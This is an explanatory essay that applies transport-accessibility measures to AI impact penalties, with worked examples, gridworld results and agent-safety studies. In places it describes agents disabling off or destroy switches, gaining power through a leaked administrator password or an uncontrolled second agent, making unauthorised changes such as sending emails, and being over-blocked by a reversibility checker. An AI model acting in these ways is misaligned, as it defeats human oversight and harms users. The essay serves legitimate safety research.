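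*Gravity measures*, such as Hansen's, use a decay function that falls smoothly. The analyst has to know how quickly people's willingness to travel fades, which depends on why and how they are travelling. Verma and colleagues fitted separate curves for five purposes and three ways of travelling. The total is also harder to interpret, because an accessibility score of 4.6 is not a number of jobs.

Results can even depend on the software. *National-Scale Multimodal Accessibility Fields from Open Geospatial Data* (Zacher, Stille-Hönig and Lienkamp, 2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which standard programs produced different travel times and accessibility maps from the same origins and destinations.

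### Competition for the same opportunities

Both kinds of sum ignore other people who want the same job. Hu and Downs (2019), in *Measuring and visualizing place-based space-time job accessibility*, point out that under Hansen's formula, a zone has the same access to jobs however many workers live there. They describe a correction that Shen published in 1998:

Aᵢ = Σ Oⱼ·f(cᵢⱼ)/Dⱼ, where Dⱼ = Σ Pₖ·f(cₖⱼ)

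Here Pₖ is the number of workers in zone k, so Dⱼ is the demand for the jobs in zone j. Suppose two towns with 1,000 workers each are equally far from 1,000 jobs, and f is 0.5 at that distance. Hansen's formula gives each town an accessibility of 500. Shen's gives 500/1,000, or 0.5 jobs per worker. If the second town grows to 9,000 workers, Hansen's figure for the first town stays at 500, but Shen's falls to 0.1.

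*Multimodal spatial availability* describes the underlying fault as treating each opportunity as inexhaustible by counting the same job for many places. *Introducing spatial availability, a singly-constrained measure of competitive accessibility* presents a related method that divides the opportunities among places so that the shares add up to the regional total. *Incorporating Competition into Dual Accessibility Assessment* (2024) adds competition to *dual* measures, which give the travel time needed to reach a given number of opportunities.

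Competition for facilities can also change which areas look disadvantaged. *The Moving Target of Urban Equity* (2026), a study of Hefei, China, measures travel time to the 20 nearest facilities and provision per person. Measuring provision per person can identify a neighbourhood that is close to clinics but shares them with too many people.

### Utility and the limits of a day

*Utility-based measures* treat the reachable destinations as a menu from which a person chooses the best option. Each option j has a value Vⱼ, which is its benefit minus the cost of getting there. People's tastes also vary in ways the analyst cannot observe. Under the usual assumption about this variation, the expected value of the best option is, apart from a constant, the *logsum*:

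A = ln Σ e^Vⱼ

The logsum is 1 for one option with a value of 1, 3.3 for ten such options and 5.6 for a hundred. Each extra option adds less than the one before, which makes sense for someone who needs only one job. If Vⱼ is ln O − βc, where β sets the rate of decay, the logsum is the logarithm of a gravity measure with exponential decay. Verma and colleagues say that utility-based measures are hard to calculate for large regions.

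The logsum would be a misleading measure of harm because it assumes that someone picks one option. A bad software update can affect every user at once, yet having a hundred times as many users would add only 4.6 to the logsum.

*Space-time measures* count what a particular person can fit around fixed commitments. Suppose someone leaves work at 5 p.m. and must collect a child from nursery at 6 p.m. If a pharmacy is 15 minutes from work and 25 minutes from the nursery, they can stop there for ten minutes, since the whole trip takes 50 minutes. A half-hour appointment at the dentist next door would make the trip 70 minutes, which is too long. Such measures need people's timetables and local opening hours, and Verma and colleagues note that these data are rarely available for large areas. A result for one person on a Tuesday may also be a poor guide to what other people can reach, or what the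 same person can reach on a Saturday.

### Equal journeys and unequal access in Santiago

*When Proximity Falls Short* (Marin-Flores, Ferres and Tenkanen, 2025) shows how much a measure of distance can miss. The study used mobile-phone records from March 2023 to estimate where about 610,000 commuters in Santiago, Chile, lived and worked, then calculated each journey on foot and by public transport. The average commute took 46 minutes. The average for the most privileged 10% was 1.01 times the average for the least privileged 40%, so the city looks almost equal by this measure.

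Access to workplaces was far less equal. In many areas, residents could reach fewer than 15% of the city's workplaces within the average commuting time, while the areas with the most access tended to be affluent. Commutes became noticeably shorter only where residents could reach about 40% of all workplaces. Marin-Flores and colleagues suggest that people everywhere spend similar amounts of time travelling, but that those in privileged areas have many more places to choose from within that time.

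The study leaves out cars, which are more common in wealthier areas and generally faster, so real commuting times may be less equal than these. It also counts all workplaces alike, whatever the jobs there pay. Even so, it shows that two groups can spend the same time travelling and have very different amounts within reach.

### Access to documents

Accessibility does not need a physical space. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, apply it to a collection of documents behind a search system. For a document d,

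A(d) = Σ o_q·f(c_dq)

The sum runs over every query q users might type. The weight o_q is the likelihood of that query, and the cost c_dq is the document's rank in the results. Azzopardi and Vinay compare choosing a query to choosing a bus, with the results as the stops along its route. Their cumulative version sets f to 1 for documents at or above a chosen rank and to 0 for those below it. Their gravity version divides o_q by the rank raised to a power β.

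Suppose a document ranks third for a query that makes up 2% of searches and twelfth for a query that makes up 5%. If users read only the first ten results, its accessibility is 0.02. If they read 20, it is 0.07, so the measure is still sensitive to the cut-off. The gravity version with β = 1 gives 0.02/3 + 0.05/12, or about 0.011.

The analogy is not exact, because a traveller has to start somewhere, while a user can type any query at any time. The sums also differ, since Hansen adds up the destinations reachable from one place, whereas Azzopardi and Vinay add up the routes that lead to one document. Their approach lets them ask whether a search system effectively hides some documents or makes spam pages too easy to find. Their paper proposes the measure but doesn't test it.

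Both directions could be useful for AI. Adding up the routes that lead to a hospital would show how exposed it is to all the agents that could affect it. An impact penalty has to use Hansen's direction, which runs from one action to everything it could affect.

### Access for an AI's actions

*Opportunity-weighted reach* is accessibility applied to an action. It uses the same formula, Σ O·f(c), but sums only over things the action could affect.

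| Term | City | Document search | AI action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A home | None | The system the AI is working on |
| O | Jobs in a zone | Likelihood of a query | People, or another measure of importance |
| c | Travel time | Rank in the results | Steps, time or effective distance |
| f | Willingness to travel that far | Willingness to read that far | Share of the effect that survives that far |
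| A | Access to jobs | Ease of finding a document | Opportunity-weighted reach |

The meaning of f changes most between cities and AI. In a city, f describes how people behave, and researchers can estimate it from travel surveys. For an AI, f should describe how effects weaken, which depends on the kind of effect, since a delay may shrink at every step while a copied fault stays the same size.

The correction for competition mostly should not carry over. Other developers' access to the code library does not make a bad edit by the agent less harmful, but if a thousand developers can edit the library, a formula like Shen's might divide the agent's reach by about a thousand. The exception is an effect that uses something up. For example, an agent that books hospital appointments can't displace more patients than there are appointments.

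Space-time limits also matter less for software than for people. An agent can work all night and act in many places at once, so its permissions restrict its reach more than time or distance does.

### The clinic's agent

Suppose the clinic's agent is considering two actions. It could change a booking rule, such as how much notice patients must give to cancel, which could affect the clinic's patients and, through referrals, the hospital's. Or it could publish an update to the code library, which could affect the library's other users as well as both groups of patients, who are affected through the booking software. Each person counts as 1, halved for each step between them and the booking software.

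| Group | People | Steps | Weight per person | Booking rule | Library update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's patients | 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 250 | 250 |
| The hospital's patients | 50,000 | 2 | 0.25 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| The library's users | 5 million | 2 | 0.25 | – | 1,250,000 |
| Total | | | | 12,750 | 1,262,750 |

The library update has about 99 times the reach of the booking rule. Neither kilometres nor steps could show this difference. The bakery is left out because neither action affects it. Even if one did, 20 people at six steps would add only about 0.3.

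The decay rate hardly changes this comparison, because the hospital's patients and the library's users, who make up almost all of the totals, are the same number of steps away. The update would have 92 times the reach if each step kept only a tenth of the weight, and 100 times with no decay. A sharp cut-off matters much more. With a limit of one step, both actions reach only the clinic's 500 patients and look identical.

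The totals depend on the decay function. Without decay, the booking rule's reach rises from 12,750 to 50,500, so a cap on total reach would mean little until someone had specified the function.

### Potential and actual effects

These totals describe what an action could affect, and the actual effect may be much smaller. An update that corrects a spelling mistake in the library's instructions has the same reach as one that deletes a function that thousands of programs rely on. To estimate impact, designers would also need to know how likely the action is to affect each person, and by how much.

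In transport, the link between access and outcomes is uncertain. Hansen compared access to jobs with housing growth in 70 areas around Washington between 1948 and 1955, after allowing for each area's vacant land. The correlation was 0.91, compared with −0.85 for driving time to the centre. But Hansen warned that the figures were high partly because they compared logarithms, and only 40% of the formula's estimates came within 30% of the actual growth.

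Volpati and Barthelemy (2019), in *Revisiting the coupling between accessibility and population growth*, found that in France's largest urban areas between 1968 and 2014, a town's level of access had almost no bearing on how fast its population grew. The 1% of towns whose access had improved most in a decade grew faster than average, but the difference later disappeared.

This gives designers a reason to consider how an action changes access, as well as how much the action can reach. Relative reachability, an impact penalty for AI agents, is based on such a change in access.

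### Whether the weights bring values back in

Counting each person as 1 ignores how badly an action affects each of them. Any choice of weights, including equal ones, is a judgement about what matters, and low-impact designs were supposed to avoid such judgements.

Arbital's *Low impact* argues that deciding which changes are important already involves values. Suppose an AI's task is to paint every car pink. The owners will notice, which is fine. But if the paint consists of tiny machines that copy themselves, the machines may consume bystanders. Both effects follow from the finished task, and the obvious difference is that people accept one and not the other. An impact measure that has to draw that distinction loses the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

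In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She described an example of Armstrong's in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but the spill could matter a great deal if the water is special in some way. Measuring the volume spilled would give the same result in both cases.

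Transport researchers have not solved this problem either. Bruno and colleagues propose value as a third dimension of access, alongside what people can reach on foot and by public transport, but they don't measure it. They list possible data sources, such as online ratings and prices, and the biases in each. For example, ratings over-represent younger and wealthier people, and prices partly reflect what customers can afford.

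One reply is that rough counts may be enough. Armstrong and Levinstein want an AI to have "no important impact", and argue that their many measurements can be loosely defined and still, together, detect a very large change. Similarly, a rough count of people might distinguish ordinary work from a catastrophe without an agreed theory of value.

This works when the difference in numbers is larger than any reasonable disagreement about weights. An action that could harm all eight billion people reaches 160,000 times as many as one that could harm the hospital's 50,000 patients. If the harm to each person is similar, someone who ranked the second action as worse would have to give each patient more than 160,000 times the weight of anyone else.

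The measure works less well for everyday side effects. A fault that affects only the library's users has a reach of 1,250,000, while one that affects only the hospital's patients has a reach of 12,500. The hospital fault would rank higher if one patient counted for more than 100 library users, which is reasonable if the patients miss operations and the users lose an hour's work. Counting people can also hide serious harm to one person. Erasing one patient's medical record scores 0.5, while sending a routine reminder to all 500 of the clinic's patients scores 250. Harm that affects no people, such as the loss of a rare species, might not count at all.

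Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a way to avoid choosing a single set of weights. Their penalty checks how much the AI would matter under many different scoring rules, and uses the largest difference. Leaving out the extra facts in their full version, the formula is

R = max |E(u′ | X) − E(u′ | not X)|

where X means that the AI was switched on, u′ is one of the scoring rules, and E is the score the AI expects under that rule. In the clinic example, one rule could count everyone equally and another could count each hospital patient as 1,000 people. The library fault would score highly under the first rule and the hospital fault under the second, so neither would look minor. However, designers must still decide which rules to include and how to put them on a common scale. A rule with large enough weights could make almost any action look serious.

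Another possibility, raised in a reply on the LessWrong page *Low impact*, is an agent that leaves something alone if it predicts that a person would call changing it problematic. Nobody would then have to list everything worth protecting. If the agent predicted badly, it might suspect that people would object to many harmless changes, which could make it cautious. But it would still be learning about human values, and its safety would depend on how it handled its uncertainty about them.

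Krakovna accepts that the measure may have to include preferences, for example as weights on the options an agent can reach. She is unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general. She sees an advantage in making low impact a separate part of an AI's goals, because people could then understand those goals more easily.

Rough counts may be most useful for deciding what to show a person. Arbital suggests that even if a measure can't separate good effects from bad ones, it could list a plan's large effects in order of size for operators to approve or reject. The clinic's owner would then see the library update near the top of the list and could check it before the agent published it. The erased medical record, with a score of 0.5, would be near the bottom.

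## Reachability penalties tested on AI agents

An action can shrink or widen an AI agent's options. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) bases an impact penalty on this idea. It treats the world as a set of *states*, each a complete description of the agent's surroundings, including which files exist and which appointments people have booked. The agent moves between states by acting. If it deletes a file that has no backup, it can never again reach a state in which that file exists, so it receives a penalty.

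### Reachability as a decay function

The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. E is the expected value, and max means the agent follows the plan that makes that value largest. If the agent can never get to y, R is 0.

In transport terms, N is a travel time and γ^N is an exponential decay function. With γ = 0.99, a state 10 steps away counts for 0.90, one 69 steps away for 0.50 and one 229 steps away for 0.10. Uncertain routes also count for less. If the best plan takes 10 steps and works only half the time, R is 0.5 × 0.90, or 0.45.

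γ can also be exactly 1. Distance then makes no difference, and R is the probability that the agent could ever get to y. A penalty based on this version ignores anything the agent can reverse, however long that would take.

### Three penalties

At each step the agent receives its task reward minus βd. This has the same form as Armstrong and Levinstein's u − μR, with β as the fixed factor and d as the measure of impact. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples of what β should achieve. An agent that has to make an omelette should break the eggs, because the reward is large and there is no other way to get it. An agent that has to cross a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps.

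They compare three versions of d. Each compares the agent's current state, s, with the baseline state, b.

*Unreachability* is d = 1 − R(s; b), which depends only on how easily the agent could get to the baseline.

*Relative reachability* looks at every state x that the world could be in:

d = (1/n) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here n is the number of states. The formula adds up the loss of reachability for every state that is harder to reach from s than from b, then divides the total by n. A gain in access to one state does not cancel a loss of access to another.

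*Attainable utility*, which Alexander Turner and co-authors proposed in 2019, replaces the states with a set of m goals:

d = (1/m) Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

Vᵢ is the best score the agent could get on goal i if it started pursuing that goal now. This version counts gains as well as losses.

Suppose that after doing nothing, an agent could reach three states in 5, 10 and 20 steps. Acting instead puts the first state out of reach for good, leaves the second 10 steps away and brings the third to 5 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the loss on the first state is 0.95 and the gain on the third is 0.13. The relative reachability penalty counts only the loss, so it is 0.95/3, or 0.32. The attainable utility penalty also counts the gain, so it is 1.08/3, or 0.36, if there is one goal for each state and reaching it earns 1 point.

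Each penalty has a rough counterpart in transport geography. The comparison is an interpretation and does not come from Krakovna and colleagues.

| Penalty | What it measures | Transport counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Access to the baseline state | Access to a single destination |
| Relative reachability | Lost access to all states | Lost access to many equally weighted destinations |
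| Attainable utility | Changed prospects for many goals | Changed access to destinations, weighted by the goals they serve |

The main difference is that a planner usually reports how much access a place has, while these penalties measure how much an action has changed that access.

### Problems with equal weights

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability partly to distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, since unreachability gives both the maximum penalty of 1. Relative reachability does distinguish them, but each additional broken vase soon adds very little to the penalty. Suppose an agent can break vases but not repair them, a state is a list of which vases are intact, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all possible states out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking two raises d to 0.75 and breaking ten raises it to 0.999, so the penalty gives an agent that has broken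 ten almost no reason to spare the other ninety.

Giving every state the same weight also makes the penalty depend on how designers divide up the world. Suppose a model of the clinic's website records which of 1,000 fonts it uses and whether the patient database exists, which makes 2,000 states. Permanently deleting the database makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Permanently fixing the font leaves only two states reachable, for a penalty of 0.999. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, as Hansen weighted zones by their jobs, and using people's feedback to set the weights.

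### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in *gridworlds*, small grids that an agent moves around one square at a time. They tried the same three baselines as Naiff and Goel: the starting state, a world where the agent never acted, and *stepwise inaction*, a world where it skips only its latest action. They trained agents with 20 random seeds, for 10,000 rounds each. They scored the best possible performance as 1 and the behaviour they wanted to prevent as 0.

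The first board is a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent has to walk to a goal square, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both scored 0. They took the dish away to avoid a penalty, because the starting state could never be restored once the customer had eaten the sushi. With either inaction baseline, the agents left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten it if they had done nothing. The unreachability penalty didn't lead the agent to take the dish even with the starting state as the baseline, but only because that state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty never varied.

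On the second board, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Here the baseline in which the agent had never acted caused the problem. The vase breaks in that baseline, so an agent that saves it is repeatedly penalized for the difference. With γ = 0.99, agents under unreachability or relative reachability collected the 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt. With γ = 1 and a penalty only on losses, they left it safe, because taking it off was reversible and incurred no penalty to offset. Stepwise inaction also solved the problem, because it penalized the agent only once for each action.

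On the third board, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. The unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline. Even after the sideways push, the agent cannot restore the exact original position, because it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both routes received the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter one. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner rules out many more future positions than pushing it to the side.

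Relative reachability and attainable utility, combined with stepwise inaction, did well on all three boards. But for each penalty on each board, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour. They could identify the best because they had written a separate score for good behaviour, which the agent never saw. Designers who had such a score for the real world would not need an impact penalty. The experiments therefore show how well each penalty can work with a well-chosen β, but not how to choose β without such a score.

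Stepwise inaction still fails to penalize some side effects. A self-driving car that would crash if it stopped acting receives no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too.

### The off switch

A fourth board tested whether the agent would let people turn it off. The round ended before the agent reached its goal unless it disabled an off switch. Krakovna and colleagues used only the starting-state and never-acted baselines on this board, because their stepwise inaction program could not handle it.

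With the never-acted baseline, the result depended on whether the penalty counted gains. Agents penalized only for lost reachability or utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change, up or down, did not. In the baseline the agent is off and can reach almost nothing, so disabling the switch gives it more options and removes none. A penalty on losses therefore does not discourage it.

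This seems to favour counting every change, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty also hinders improvements that people want. For example, if the clinic's agent set up a backup system, the penalty would penalise it for becoming able to restore files that it could not restore before. The off-switch result also depends on how designers model a shutdown. On another board, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the round continues, the two kinds of penalty did not differ in this way.

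Naiff and Goel describe another weakness that Stuart Armstrong identified in penalties on gains. The agent can build a second agent that it does not control. The penalty counts only what the first agent can do, so the second can become very powerful without increasing the penalty. A penalty on losses does not have this loophole, but it lets the first agent gain unlimited power. Naiff and Goel argue that a powerful enough agent could do great damage while keeping all its own options.

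### Larger environments

Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between every pair of states, which is possible only in very small worlds. A world described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states and about a million pairs, while one described by thirty has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. They suggested using a representative sample of states instead of all of them.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a way to avoid the pairs. The agent learns a single number for each state, which tends to rise when something hard to reverse happens, such as a vase breaking. The penalty is the rise in that number from one step to the next. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

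Naiff and Goel also cover a later version called the *future tasks* approach. It rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks that it could also have done in the baseline. If the environment has no randomness, this is equivalent to relative reachability.

Attainable utility is also hard to scale up, because designers have to calculate the best score the agent could get on every goal. Overman and Bayati avoid this by having other AI models score each action and a cautious alternative. The penalty is the sum, across these models, of the differences between the two scores. In a text adventure game, their loosest setting cut the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward. The penalty has the same form as the attainable utility penalty, but it measures differences between scores rather than what the agent can reach.

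### Tests on language-model agents

Language-model agents still cause many of the side effects that these penalties were meant to prevent. On *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of harmless coding tasks, leading agents averaged over 95.1% task accuracy but completed only 37.0% of tasks without causing unintended harm.

Most of the systems that researchers have tried on such agents use a simpler test of whether the agent could undo its next action. This is close to measuring unreachability when the only state to be reached is the one just before the action.

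In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tools would reverse the change and how completely. When the agent tries to use the tool, the program looks for a series of steps that would undo the action, scores the series by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. For example, if cancelling a flight requires a fee, booking it might score 0.7, and the program would block the booking.

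Researchers tested the program with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had done best without the program scored lower with it. At the shop, five of the six scored lower. These results show that blocking actions the agent cannot easily undo can stop a competent agent from doing its job, but task reward does not measure how much harm the program prevented.

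A successful undo can still do harm if other people have made changes since the agent acted. In *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent edited a file and someone else then added to it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased the other person's addition. Removing a database table that the agent had created left the database looking just as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had later added to the table. The starting-state baseline has the same fault here as in the sushi restaurant example. A merge program kept both sets of edits when they were in different paragraphs, but did not merge them when they overlapped.

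Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an action is fully reversible only if someone saved a complete record of the earlier state, the agent's user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sorted 536 tools into five classes and put 21.5% in the strictest, which includes anything that sends information to outsiders. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the originals.

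Relative reachability is meant to keep good states within reach, but in control engineering, "reachability" often refers to states that a system should avoid. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) takes the control-engineering approach and limits the probability that an agent will trigger an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, at any point before its task ends. The limit does not depend on which model controls the agent, and the tests covered a scripted agent and three language models.

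### What "near" means for these penalties

Under all three of Krakovna and colleagues' penalties, a state is near if the agent can reach it quickly, whether or not it is close to the agent's task or to the people a change would affect. Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical* because they depend on the particular agent's abilities.

To see the difference, suppose the clinic's agent has a model of the world that contains only files, the baseline is the state just before each action, and γ is 0.99.

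| Action | Steps the agent needs to undo it | Unreachability | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a fault to the code library | 1 | 0.01 | 500,000 |
| Deleting an empty test folder with no backup | Cannot undo it | 1 | 0 |
| Erasing a medical record with no backup | Cannot undo it | 1 | 1 |

The agent can correct the library in one step by publishing a new version, so the penalty is close to zero, even though half a million people have already installed the faulty one. The penalty for the empty folder is a hundred times as large, and equal to the penalty for the medical record. Relative reachability would penalize the record more than the folder only if the model happened to contain more states that depend on the record.

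A better model would include the users' computers and the work they lost. The agent could not return to a state in which nobody had installed the fault, so the library edit would score 1 too. These penalties therefore work only as well as the model they use, and a complete model is hard to build.

Language models might write such models of the world, but not yet reliably. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models with states, actions and probabilities. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a model that ran correctly, but only 28 matched the version a person had written. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two good models can divide the same game into states differently. But even a difference like this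 can change the relative reachability penalty, as the fonts did.

Distance also shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. If a construction robot could rebuild a house in ten steps, demolishing it would have an unreachability of only about 0.10. The penalty would be this low even if the robot never rebuilt the house, because it depends on whether the robot could. With stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized once and then has no further reason to rebuild.

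Still, reachability can distinguish between side effects that a list of permissions treats alike. In the office tests from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, common unauthorised changes included replying to emails and commenting on support tickets. An agent can often delete a comment, but it cannot undo an email that someone has already read. About half of the runs with an unauthorised change, or 7.6% of all runs, had effects that people outside the organisation could see.

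### Measuring people's options instead

A penalty could use the same mathematics and ask what people can reach, rather than what the agent can. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a measure of this kind, which they describe as a compromise between reachability and attainable utility. A person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

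The sum runs over many goals g that the person might have. V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve the goal if they tried, with less weight on later success. The agent does not need to know which of these goals people have, but it needs a model of how they behave, including their habits and mistakes.

For example, suppose a patient can choose any of eight appointments and only the appointments count as goals. If booking always works, the sum is 8 and the patient has 3 bits of power. If a fault makes each booking fail half the time, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and the patient has 1 bit. The patient loses 2 bits even if the agent could repair the fault in one step. Because V(g) is squared, two appointments that can always be booked add more to the sum than four whose bookings fail half the time.

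Heitzig and Potham add up different people's power by giving each person a score of −2^(−ξW), where W is the person's power and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total protects people with few options. With ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options lowers the total more than any gain for one other person could raise it, if that other person already had at least one such choice. Small gains for a large crowd could still outweigh the loss. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a rule for larger groups, under which protecting one person's last choice against gains for 50,000 others with a single choice each would require a ξ of about 15.6.

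In a test of the 2025 version, a locked door on the board stood between a person and part of the room, and the robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The board had only one person, so the test could not show how the robot would handle a conflict between people.

It also did not test low impact, because the robot's aim was to increase people's power, and an agent could change the world a great deal while pursuing that aim. Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could instead use the measure as a limit, by giving the agent another task and forbidding it to let human power fall below its starting level. This would be closer to an impact penalty, but it would compare the world with its starting state. As in the sushi restaurant example, the agent might then interfere with people's own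 choices, such as by stopping someone from making a permanent commitment.

Measuring people's options does not guarantee that an agent will leave its off switch working either. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot with one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Under most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it expects people to pause it often, or judges its help to be very valuable, it may disable the pause button too.

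## Actions that work like hubs

A *hub* is a node through which an unusually large share of a network's paths or traffic passes. A small action that involves a hub can have enormous reach. The clinic's agent could send an effect out through a hub by publishing a new version of the code library that millions of users depend on. It could also move itself to a hub, for example by reading an administrator's password that someone left in a file on the clinic's server. Reading the file changes nothing for any patient, but it lets the agent change much more than it could before.

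An impact penalty can count the effects of the library update as soon as the agent predicts them. Reading the password has almost no effects to count until the agent uses it, and by then the agent may be hard to stop.

### Three measures of a hub

The simplest measure of a node's importance is its number of links, or *degree*. A second measure, *closeness*, is 1 divided by the sum of the node's distances to all the others:

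closeness(s) = 1 / Σ dist(s, s′)

The third, *betweenness*, is the number of pairs of other nodes whose shortest path runs through the node. If a pair has several equally short paths, each path counts as an equal fraction of that pair.

These measures can give different results. Suppose two offices have four computers each. Within an office, every computer is linked to the other three. One computer in each office, the gateway, is also linked to a relay that joins the two offices.

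| Node | Links | Sum of distances | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relay | 2 | 14 | 0.071 | 16 |
| Each gateway | 4 | 15 | 0.067 | 15 |
| Each other computer | 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0 |

The relay has the fewest links but the highest closeness and betweenness. All 16 pairs of computers in different offices have to communicate through it.

If someone installs a second relay beside the first, the relays and the gateways then have the same closeness, 0.063, but different betweenness. Each relay handles half of the 16 pairs, so relay betweenness falls to 8, while the gateways' rises to 18.5.

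The number of links a node has shows how many things an AI could change directly from it. Closeness shows how soon an effect starting there could reach everything else, and betweenness shows how much of the communication between other nodes the AI could read, alter or block. All three can be used to find hubs, but they treat every node as equally important, so they don't show whether a hub leads to a hospital or to a thousand empty test folders.

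### Anchorage and the world air network

Real networks contain nodes like the relay. In *The world-wide air transportation network*, Guimerà, Mossa and colleagues used flight schedules from the first week of November 2000 to build a network of 3,883 cities. They linked two cities if a non-stop passenger flight ran between them, then compared each city's number of links with its betweenness.

| Rank by betweenness | City | Betweenness (average city = 1) | Links |
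|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | 58.8 | 250 |
| 2 | Anchorage | 55.2 | 39 |
| 3 | London | 54.7 | 242 |
| 7 | Port Moresby | 43.4 | 38 |
| 8 | Frankfurt | 41.5 | 237 |

Anchorage has less than a sixth as many links as Paris, but nearly the same betweenness. When Guimerà and colleagues shuffled the links at random, cities with many links were also the most central. Anchorage's real betweenness was 16.7 times its betweenness in the shuffled network, compared with 1.2 times for Paris.

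This happens because the network contains distinct groups of cities. Alaska has many airports for its population, and most of them have flights only to other Alaskan airports. A few, especially Anchorage, have flights to the rest of the United States. Some Canadian airports are closer, but the network had no flights to them from Alaska, which Guimerà and colleagues attribute to political constraints. Port Moresby plays a similar role for Papua New Guinea.

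To find such cities, they measured how evenly a city's links are spread across the groups:

P = 1 − Σ (κ/k)²

Here k is the city's total number of links, κ is the number that lead to one particular group, and the sum runs over all the groups. A city with all its links inside its own group scores 0, and one with half its links in each of two groups scores 0.5. About 95% of cities had most or all of their links inside their own group. The cities that connected different groups were usually hubs within their own, as Anchorage is in Alaska. A designer looking for hubs in a software network could therefore start by counting links within each organisation. This might miss some nodes that connect organisations. Guimerà and colleagues note that in certain biological networks, nodes with few links often connect the groups.

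Plain betweenness counts a weekly flight to a village the same as an hourly flight to a capital. *Dynamics of Air Transport Networks* (2016), a review, describes a later index of hub centrality that accounts for flight frequency, detours, waiting times and the quality of the destinations. By that index, US airports held 75.3% of the world total in 2000. By plain betweenness, only seven of the 25 most central cities that year were in the United States. The two figures measure different things, but the large gap suggests that weights can greatly change which hubs seem to matter.

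### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration update to its software on Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update went out at 04:09 UTC and the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

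The update contained settings and no program code. CrowdStrike had a program that checked such files before release, but a bug in the checker let a faulty one through. When the security software loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike released full versions of its software in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Settings updates did not go through the same stages.

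The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the broad economic and social effects to the customers involved, many of which run critical services. A count of machines would therefore have understated the damage.

Withdrawing the update took one step, but it did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. If a penalty had depended only on whether CrowdStrike could withdraw the update, releasing it would have counted as almost harmless.

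Effects can also outlast the repair of the hub. In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the cloud company Amazon Web Services describes a failure it had in October 2025. Two copies of a program were updating the network address of a database service in Northern Virginia. One was running late and replaced the newest address record with an old one. The other then deleted that record as out of date, which left the address empty, so nothing could connect to the database.

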